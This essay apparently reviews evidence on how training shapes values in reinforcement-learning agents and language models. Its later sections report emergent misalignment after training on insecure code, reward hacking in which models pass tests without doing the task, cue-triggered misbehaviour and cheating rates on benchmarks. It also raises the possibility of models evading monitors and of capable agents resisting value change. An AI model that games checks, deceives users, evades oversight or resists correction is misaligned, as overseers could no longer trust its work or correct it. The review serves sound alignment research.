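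Byrnes finds many of the essay's optimistic arguments plausible if future AI resembles language models, though he also finds some pessimistic arguments plausible in that case. He asked Pope and Belrose to say clearly that the essay wouldn't apply to very different systems. Belrose, speaking only for herself, refused. She thinks the arguments hold for nearly any AI whose connections developers can adjust directly, and that developers could deal with continual learning by letting an AI learn in various environments and watching what happens.

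The dispute is only partly about the kind of AI. It is also about whether adjusting a network can remove a motive that hasn't yet affected its behaviour. Training changes whatever affects the score, and a motive that stays inactive until the right moment may hardly affect it. Training would erase such a motive only if the motive took up capacity that the network needed for its work, and that could vary between networks.

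Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if there were an easy technical way to control AI. He expects that somebody would fail to use it, or would deliberately build an AI with ambitious goals of its own. Part of the gap between his estimate and theirs is therefore unrelated to how values form.

### Where the predictions differ

Neither side has explicitly made all of the predictions below, but they follow from the arguments above. These predictions apply to a capable agent that plans and keeps learning.

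| Training situation | Shard theory | Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents get the same rewards in a different order, then live in the same world | They keep different values | They become alike, unless one locks its values in early |
| Inspectors catch 10% of cheating, but the agent never happens to cheat in training | It has no particular wish to cheat | It cheats once it can plan and judges that it is safe |
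| Traps catch the agent early and often | It may come to dislike cheating | It learns to recognise traps |
| Trainers make occasional random mistakes | The intended value is slightly weaker | Mistakes matter if the agent can learn to predict or cause them |
| The agent could take control of the button that gives it reward | It usually sticks to the task it has learned to value | It may want the task, the reward or both, and wants the reward more after trying it |
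| Kind people raise the agent, but it gets reward only for finished tasks | It may care about people if they featured in its rewarded thoughts | It treats people as useful and doesn't care about them |
| The agent has Approval Reward and learns that training will change its values | It resists losing what it values | It may welcome the change if people it admires would approve |

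## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Small neural networks have no innate social instincts, so researchers can use them to see more clearly than in people or animals what simple rewards produce on their own. The networks start with random connections, though their design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers can also change one number in the reward function and train them again.

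### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network that Turner studied, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese elsewhere and watched where the network went. Turner supervised the project.

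The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. The team analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4% accurate. A statistical model was 82.4% accurate using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Walls can make nearby cheese many steps away, but the straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after the team adjusted for the number of steps. The network was therefore more likely to pursue cheese that looked close, which resembles shard theory's prediction that people care more about a child they can see.

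The team also examined 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through the network's layers. The squares in each grid correspond roughly to places in the maze. In 11 channels, the high values followed the cheese. When the team replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11% of cases.

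Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the grids often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways. The team could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time, without the two edits interfering with each other.

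The network therefore had at least two goals, and its surroundings affected which one it pursued. Shard theory defines values broadly enough to include these goals. But the edits may have changed where the network perceived cheese rather than how strongly it pursued it. Subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding more of the signal didn't make the network pursue cheese more strongly.

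A simpler explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a learner picks up a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that got a reward only for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the end of the level instead. Similarly, the cheese was always near the corner during training, so the rewards didn't distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Mini and colleagues use the same term for their network's behaviour. Shard theory adds that both goals can survive and that context selects between them, which is what happened here. However, the team chose its three distances after trying 11 measures, so the theory didn't predict which features would matter. Byrnes also expects learners to come to like things that accompany reward, so the result doesn't count against him.

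An agent also doesn't need a separate part of its network for each goal. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the work to mazes with several targets and found no specialised channels for them. Instead, the network marked regions of interest with strongly negative values, which rose as the agent collected the items there.

### Whether early goals last

Shard theory, unlike Byrnes's account, gives early rewards a lasting influence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the effect of early training using 108 maze agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They trained the other 96 to reach one kind for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 possible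 pairs of 24 objects.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would usually choose in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued the first goal's features somewhat, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

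Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the features of the current goal until their total reaches a target. In a simplified version with two features per goal and an invented target of 2, each feature of the goal changes by

(2 − current value of the goal) ÷ 2

Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" from 0 to 1 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, "red" already supplies 1, so "red" and "diamond" rise by only 0.5 each. Reversing the order gives a different result:

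| Training order | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, for example, which is a known tendency of this type of network. The model predicted the agents' choices well, but a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. Order therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of order from chance in any single case.

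These findings modestly support shard theory. In the runs that produced them, the second stage contained only the new goal, so an agent trained first on crosses and then on diamonds never had the experience of reaching a cross and getting no reward. Byrnes thinks desires fade through that kind of disappointment. To test his view, the second stage would have to include the old goal without its reward and last long enough for the desire to fade.

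### Rewards for fairness and for the group

Other researchers put several agents in games where selfishness hurts everyone. In Cleanup, agents get 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if waste fills the river, and nobody gets points for cleaning it. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some nearby. Agents rewarded only for their own apples usually fail at both.

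Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a reward for fairness. With five agents, each agent's reward was roughly

own points − (α/4) × total amount by which others are ahead − (β/4) × total amount by which others are behind

The researchers call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. They compare recent points so that agents needn't eat at the same moment. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, if one agent has 10 recent points and the other four have 4 each, the leader loses 0.3 for guilt and each of the others loses 7.5 for envy.

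In Cleanup, groups did well when all five agents had a guilt penalty, and two of the agents regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, one agent with an envy penalty was enough to protect the apples because it fined agents that took too many, though the fines wasted much of the group's gain. Both penalties stopped helping when the researchers delayed them. A fairness reward can therefore work by giving agents immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise appear much later.

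Hughes and colleagues describe the guilty agents as quite exploitable, since guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it. They also warn that rewarding agents for the group's total reward makes them depend too much on the partners they trained with.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested that second concern in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They trained agents on 21 games for a billion steps each, stopped all learning, and introduced unfamiliar partners. Some agents had been rewarded for their own points and others for the group's average. On the whole, the group-reward agents scored worse with strangers. In two games, they had done about as well as selfish agents in training but scored close to random play afterward, because they had learned only to cooperate and selfish strangers took advantage of them.

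But the strangers usually earned more with group-reward agents than with selfish ones, so the helpful behaviour did last with new partners, including those who didn't return it. It is less clear whether this resembles care, because an agent that cleans the river whoever is there may just have a habit of cleaning. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) note that agents with shared rewards often specialise in the helpful work and keep doing it however the group changes.

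Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained among partners with different social preferences learned to adjust to whoever they were with, and in some situations did better with strangers (*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*).

Leibo and colleagues' agents couldn't transfer their cooperation from one game to another, since the games can differ in what agents see and can do. Their test also doesn't show what would happen without the social reward, because the agents had stopped learning and couldn't discover that helping was no longer rewarded.

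### Rewards for a partner's welfare

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built something closer to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. One agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner who couldn't get any. Each agent had an energy level, and its "drive" measured how far that level was from healthy. The agent with food got a reward whenever this total fell:

own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

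Agents rewarded only for reducing their own drive rarely shared food, even when they could see how hungry their partner was, while those rewarded for reducing the pair's total drive did share. In a version where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only knew its partner's state, and about 2,800 when it was also rewarded for reducing the total.

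In that version, the agent had to infer its partner's hunger from the partner's outward expression. It learned how its own expressions matched its own energy levels, then applied the same mapping to the partner. The learned predictors in Byrnes's account use a similar method. The experiment shows that this method can work in a simple case, but Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical expressions and programmed when to apply the mapping to the partner, and in people both conditions would have had to evolve.

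*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applied the same idea to harder games. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then estimated how others were doing by predicting what it would have earned in their place. In Escape Room, some agents must lose a point by pulling a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull it, while the best of the new agents reached the highest possible group score. In Cleanup, the researchers made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. The other three still estimated those two agents' rewards using the value apples had for themselves, and no version learned to give the two more apples.

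The failure of Yoshida and Man's selfish agents to share food is consistent with both shard theory and Byrnes's claim that kindness needs a suitable reward. Shard theory doesn't predict kindness in these agents, because feeding the partner never led to anything they found rewarding. None of these experiments included a fair test, which would give the agent a crude reward for a partner's smile, let it learn to feed the partner, and then remove that reward.

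Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed the social signal from a hand-built planner, not a trained network. The planner chose whatever it expected to improve its own state, which partly depended on its partner's hunger. It always helped when the signal was intact and never helped when Sanyal switched it off or scrambled it. That result follows almost directly from the design. A trained agent could keep helping for a while after losing the signal, out of learned habits or desires, and it would be interesting to measure how long.

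### Changing the reward slightly

Byrnes and one of his commenters disagreed about how much a small change in reward matters. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) varied the size of a guilt penalty in a two-agent lottery. In each round, one agent chose between a safe payment and a gamble for both players. If the agent gambled and its partner received less than the gamble's average payoff, the agent lost the partner's shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. A typical gamble paid either 15 points above or 15 points below its average, so the penalty averaged 7.5 points times the weight.

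| Guilt weight | Average penalty for a typical gamble | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 15% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 46% |

People playing a similar game for themselves and a partner chose safely 48% of the time. Mehta and Shah estimated the weight of 1.118 from those people's reported happiness, but the estimate was so uncertain (standard error 7.39) that the agents' close match to people's choices may be luck. They also trained the agents only once at each weight. The broad pattern is still informative, since raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 had a much larger effect than raising it from 0 to 0.5.

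McKee and colleagues found a sharper change in Cleanup. They gave each agent a preferred split of rewards, expressed as an angle from 0° (everything for itself) to 90° (everything for others). Groups that all preferred an equal split, at 45°, earned almost nothing. Mixed groups averaging 60° earned about 320 points in total, and those averaging 75° earned about 1,940, but groups with every agent at 90° earned about 560. In Harvest, the same changes had a more gradual effect, so how sharply earnings changed depended on the task as well as the reward.

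How the reward accounts for the future can matter just as much. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Cleanup an aversion to inequality and let them consider each other's prospects as well as recent earnings, so that they wouldn't see an agent cleaning the river as a failure. The five agents then shared both the cleaning and the apples about equally. But when agents could see only part of the map, their estimates of each other's prospects became misleading and cooperation collapsed. Removing the estimates partly restored it. These results support Byrnes's warning that copying a human social drive imperfectly could produce very different behaviour.

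The learned goal can also change while the intended goal stays the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ordinary training on randomly varied grid worlds with methods that select situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The latter were less likely to produce agents that pursued the wrong goal. This fits shard theory's emphasis on the situations in which rewards arrive, and it means that even a well-chosen reward function doesn't fully determine which goal an agent learns.

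### What small agents can say about people

Turner limited his argument about reward to policy-gradient methods, which were used to train most of the agents in these experiments, so the maze results test his argument where it is strongest. People also plan and can think about reward itself, so the results may not carry over to them.

The difference affects nearly every prediction where the two accounts disagree. A maze agent can't foresee that training will change its goals, so it can't try to protect them. If an early goal lasts, the network may have become less able to learn, an effect that Brown and Young acknowledge is well known. A maze agent also can't work out that a new kind of cheating would be safe, which Byrnes expects capable planners to do.

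The social agents have a similar limitation. These experiments don't establish that an agent in Cleanup has any idea of another agent's good, apart from the apples, waste and movements it has learned to respond to. The woman at the station could help the lost boy in a way she had never tried because she understood what he needed. A small agent that failed to help in a new way might lack the right reward, or it might not understand enough about the other agent.

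These experiments are therefore better evidence of which mechanisms can work than of which ones people need. Reward alone can produce several goals that depend on context, as shard theory says, and an agent can use what it has learned about its own states to respond to another agent's, as Byrnes proposes. But the agents that responded to a partner's need did so because programmers had made that need part of the agents' reward.

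## Evidence from language models

Yoshida and Man's agents rarely shared food unless their reward included the partner's hunger. Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, are usually considerate to their users, although they have nothing like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. Before they get any rewards, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. A model may comfort a grieving user because of its later rewards, or because kind people reply that way in the text it learned from.

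### Kindness copied from text

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the way language models learn limits what we can infer from them about other learners. Prediction training turns an observation directly into behaviour, because a model that expects a certain word next becomes likely to produce it. A model can therefore copy kindness without wanting to copy anyone. Byrnes thinks brains work differently. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, and they are more likely to want to if they admire the skateboarder. He traces that desire ultimately to innate rewards.

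Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation. To illustrate this, he made up the chances that a model would produce a difficult proof after each stage of training. The last column converts these chances into bits, where each additional bit doubles the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
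| Rewards based on people's or an AI's judgments | 1% | 3.3 |
| Rewards for answers a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, predicting text accounts for about 95% of the gain, which is close enough to support his point. But bits are a poor measure of what shapes a model's character. If a model can already write equally well as an honest person or a swindler, one bit is enough to choose between them, and that bit would matter more to users than most of the others.

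Byrnes thinks current models are mostly nice because, in human writing, a kind act is seldom the first step of a betrayal. Rewarding answers that people like removes a lot of rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end when an opportunity arose. He expects rewards for checkable answers, which favour whatever succeeds, to make models more ruthless, and he cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He allows that developers can fix some of the loopholes that taught models to cheat, but he expects imitation of human writing to matter less as reinforcement grows. He also thinks brain-like AI wouldn't learn by this kind of imitation. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* was surprised that a recent version of Claude Code was so capable and still friendly, but Byrnes continued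 to predict ruthless AI.

Pope takes nearly the opposite view in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks human values form fairly simply, on principles not very different from those behind current deep learning. If so, language models are relevant examples of learners that acquired human-like values without a hypothalamus. Belrose has said she doesn't see why the differences between human imitation and prediction training matter for safety, and she doubts brains cleanly separate what they expect from what they want.

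Language models can learn considerate behaviour without having a human reward function. But they learn from text written by people who had one, so they can't show whether such behaviour would exist if nobody had ever had social instincts. They are more useful for studying how later training changes a character they already have.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on sample answers to coding requests that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. The trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When the researchers reworded the questions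 to resemble coding tasks, the figure rose to 65%. Training on secure code had no such effect.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with many other kinds of training data:

- Training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 0% to about 41%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).
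- *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained to show narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. In a deception task, they told harmful lies at about 48% of opportunities, compared with 34% for the original models.
- Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It also became somewhat misaligned, although there is nothing harmful about bad music.
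- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Both the most popular and the least popular answers produced some misalignment, and the unpopular ones produced more.

One explanation is that models learn from human text what sort of character writes each sort of text. If careless or malicious people tend to write insecure code, a model can fit examples of such code by becoming more like those people in general. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that earlier learning matters. On two large sets of questions, a model's scores after narrow training correlated at about 0.3 with its scores after prediction training alone, so the earlier scores accounted for about 9% of the variation. Patterns inside the network before narrow training predicted more of it, between 20% and 50%.

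The broad change also seems easier to learn than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for risky financial advice and found no run that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

Shard theory suggests that most of the change should stay close to coding, where training happened. The higher rate on coding-style questions fits this, but the 20% rate on unrelated questions is more surprising. A shard theorist could say that training strengthened a general tendency to be malicious, which affects decisions almost everywhere. But we wouldn't expect a programmer who started leaving security flaws in her code to begin praising Nazis soon afterwards. The result is weak evidence about how children's values form, because the spread may depend on how language models learn about characters from text, and because these models learned from sample answers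 rather than rewards.

### Cues that bring misbehaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless examples could prevent the spread. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, or trained a model on insecure code first and then used the conversations to repair it.

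| Training of GPT-4o | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | Being bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | Request to format the answer as code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | The same request | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | The same request | Near 0% | 0.4% |

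The first three rows look a lot like the context-bound influences that shard theory describes. But the cue brings back a wide range of harmful answers, not only bad recipes or bad code, so the context seems to select a whole character rather than one narrow habit.

The last row bears on whether early training lasts. After 10,000 examples of good behaviour, only a tiny trace of the first lesson remained. If people forgot their early values this thoroughly after moving to a new environment, Byrnes's account of continuous learning would look right.

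### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to do this during realistic reinforcement learning, so their study is closer to the dispute about rewards than Betley's is. Dubiński and colleagues report that the cheating led to broader misbehaviour. Further training on chat-style prompts, with rewards based on human feedback, stopped the misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the effect remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

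MacDiarmid's team then told the model during training that hacking was allowed. This reduced the rate of broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the team evaluated the model without that instruction. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

Betley's study included a similar comparison. Some models learned from the same insecure code, but the users in their training examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models showed almost no broad misalignment in ordinary tests.

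Both sets of code examples showed the same outward act, but their effect depended on why someone might have written the code, so training must have strengthened more than the act itself. A helpful character could write a flawed program for a teacher, but slipping the same flaw past a customer would be dishonest. Maya's hug is similar, since it can strengthen her attention to her brother or her wish for an audience.

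Tan and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. Training changes a network more when an example was improbable. The surprise of an example with probability p is

log₂(1/p)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a model starts with a 1% chance of writing a certain flawed answer. The surprise is 6.6 bits, so training has a lot to change. If an instruction to write flawed code raises the chance to 90%, the surprise is only 0.15 bits, and training puts little pressure on the model to become worse in general. In a simpler demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

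The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour to prevent misalignment. An instruction of similar length and style that described the model only as writing code for users didn't prevent it.

Less reassuringly, the model may learn to misbehave whenever its prompt contains something resembling the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of this too. They trained a model on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The model almost never gave its name as Hitler without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes made it answer as Hitler. They also reexamined the teaching version of the insecure code and found that GPT-4.1 models trained on it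 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a similar educational explanation.

Anthropic's method may suffer less from this problem because its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues ran a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers. On tests that repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time when it had learned from its own answers, and 22% when it had learned from another model's. For another model, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that reduction remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers it had led to, which gave a rate of 6.3%, so the result is not strong evidence that the reasons matter.

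### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested more directly whether a model's reasoning matters. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. When an instruction encouraged the model to do whatever it took to pass, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, checked them, and trained the model on the resulting 146 examples with the instruction removed.

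The model became more likely to cheat, even though it was trained only on honest solutions. Half of the written reasoning in the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, cheating fell, as one would normally expect.

Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that this might happen, called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. The experiment supports him, because the training strengthened thoughts about passing the tests along with honest programming, and those thoughts later led the model to cheat.

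Several readers questioned how much the experiment showed. One pointed out that training a model to produce the written reasoning doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden computations that originally produced it, since a network could in principle learn to write the same words in another way. Others wanted to see what happened if the model trained only on the final programs, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. The effect also depended on how the model behaved before training. GPT-4.1 already cheated often, and training on the same examples reduced its cheating, though by less than when the instruction stayed in place.

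Turner thought few people before 2022 had recognized that the effect of training depends on why a learner acted, but he named Byrnes as a possible exception. So the result supports a view of learning that Turner and Byrnes probably share, but it doesn't show which of them is right about social instincts.

### Training for moral conduct

Other researchers have tried to give language models better values on purpose. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Suppose that both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both refuse, while someone who exploits a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other player does, a selfish player earns 1 more point by refusing, but if the reward is the two players' total, cooperating earns 2 more.

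Tennant and colleagues tried rewards based on consequences, like this one, and others based on the action itself. The rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports a stronger test. The researchers trained a model with moral rewards in purely numerical games, then put it in unrelated environments that used ordinary language. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%. This worked with public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, but not with games in which pairs of players return each other's favours. This may be because returning favours is often a good strategy for a selfish player, so it gives a model less reason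 to consider others. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

This is good evidence that rewards in one setting can improve behaviour in a very different one. But the researchers put moral goals into the reward, and the model had read a great deal about cooperation before it played, so the result isn't evidence that crude rewards are enough.

#### Making self and other more alike

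Byrnes proposes that people understand others' feelings partly by reusing what they have learned about their own. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried a related idea in language models. They used training to make a network's activity more similar for pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about "you" or someone called Bob. In one pair, for example, the sentences were about recommending a room to yourself and recommending it to Bob.

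In the main test, the model played a character who wanted to steal an expensive object, and Bob, a burglar, asked which room it was in. Sending him to the wrong room counted as deception. The researchers also tried two new stories, one about a treasure hunt and one about finding a key to escape. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape |
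|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 74 → 17 | 100 → 99.7 | 99 → 59 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100 → 9 | 100 → 0 | 99 → 7 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100 → 3 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After training, they could still usually identify where Bob believed an object was when it wasn't where he had seen it, so the training hadn't completely removed their ability to distinguish him from themselves.

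The two larger models did well on the new stories, but all three stories have the same structure. In each, a model can give the honest answer by telling Bob what it would tell itself, without caring what happens to him. A harder test would involve someone who wants or needs something different from what the model wants, because treating that person as a copy of oneself would be a mistake. Byrnes also rejects the idea that empathy appears by default once a learner understands other minds, pointing out that hunters use their understanding of animals to kill them.

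#### Training a character

Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models to have a chosen character, using written descriptions of the traits they want. The companies haven't published all the details, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version in *Open Character Training* (2025). For each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model acted out the character, and three smaller models learned to prefer its answers to their own. The smaller models then wrote about themselves and held conversations with themselves in character, and trained on the resulting text.

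To measure the change, the researchers offered each model pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and had another model judge which trait the first model displayed. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. The new characters also held up better than ordinary instructions when users tried to make the models drop them.

Byrnes predicts that learners with the same reward function will become alike, but this result doesn't really test that. The models had copied the same teacher, so we would expect them to become alike anyway. The study also measured how the models spoke more than what they did. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own style. To test for genuine care, researchers would have to check whether the caring version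 gives up one of its own goals when a person needs help.

Earlier training seems to influence the results of character training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which associations about AI that models formed during prediction training still affected their behaviour after further training. Shard theorists might compare these associations to early values, although the models didn't acquire them through reward.

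### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured cheating by AI agents in 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the December 2026 results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity would cheat at least once in 100 independent opportunities about 55% of the time.

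Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get rewards for passing a check without doing the task. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat. Its researchers similarly suspected that differences in cheating between models came from training and alignment techniques.

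That is plausible, but we can't tell from the rates alone which technique is responsible. Companies train on different text and tasks, with different amounts of reinforcement. One company's rate may be lower because it fixed more loopholes, told its models during training that hacking was allowed, or trained them harder against dishonesty. These explanations have different implications for how values form.

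The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. He also warned that training may teach models to evade monitors, in which case some cheating could go unrecorded.

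Byrnes expects reinforcement to make models more ruthless. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models count against the simple idea that training on checkable tasks must produce frequent cheating. They count less clearly against Byrnes, because he had already allowed for developers fixing loopholes and is more concerned about what a model would do if it were sure nobody would find out. To isolate the effect of reinforcement, a company would have to train copies of the same model that differed only in how much reinforcement they got, or in whether their tasks contained loopholes.

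### Which predictions these results bear on

These results most strongly support shard theory's claim about attention. Azarbal's honest examples and Betley's teaching examples both suggest that the reasons behind an act affect what a model learns from it. Anthropic's result also challenges a simple reading of Byrnes's claim that the reward function largely determines what an agent wants, because telling the model that hacking was allowed changed its later behaviour without changing what earned a reward. Byrnes can reply that his claim is about capable agents that learn mainly from rewards for a long time, whereas these models got most of their character from text.

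The evidence on whether early influences last is mixed. Training on ten thousand helpful conversations nearly erased the effects of earlier training on insecure code, while much of the misbehaviour in Anthropic's study survived later training. But that later training used chat-style prompts, and the misbehaviour survived in tests where the model acted as an agent. As in Brown and Young's mazes, the model may never have been in a situation where the old behaviour went unrewarded.

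None of these experiments tests Byrnes's prediction that kindness won't appear without a suitable reward function, because every model had already learned from kind people's writing. The experiments also leave open whether a capable agent would resist training that threatened its values, and whether it would cheat if it were certain it wouldn't be caught.
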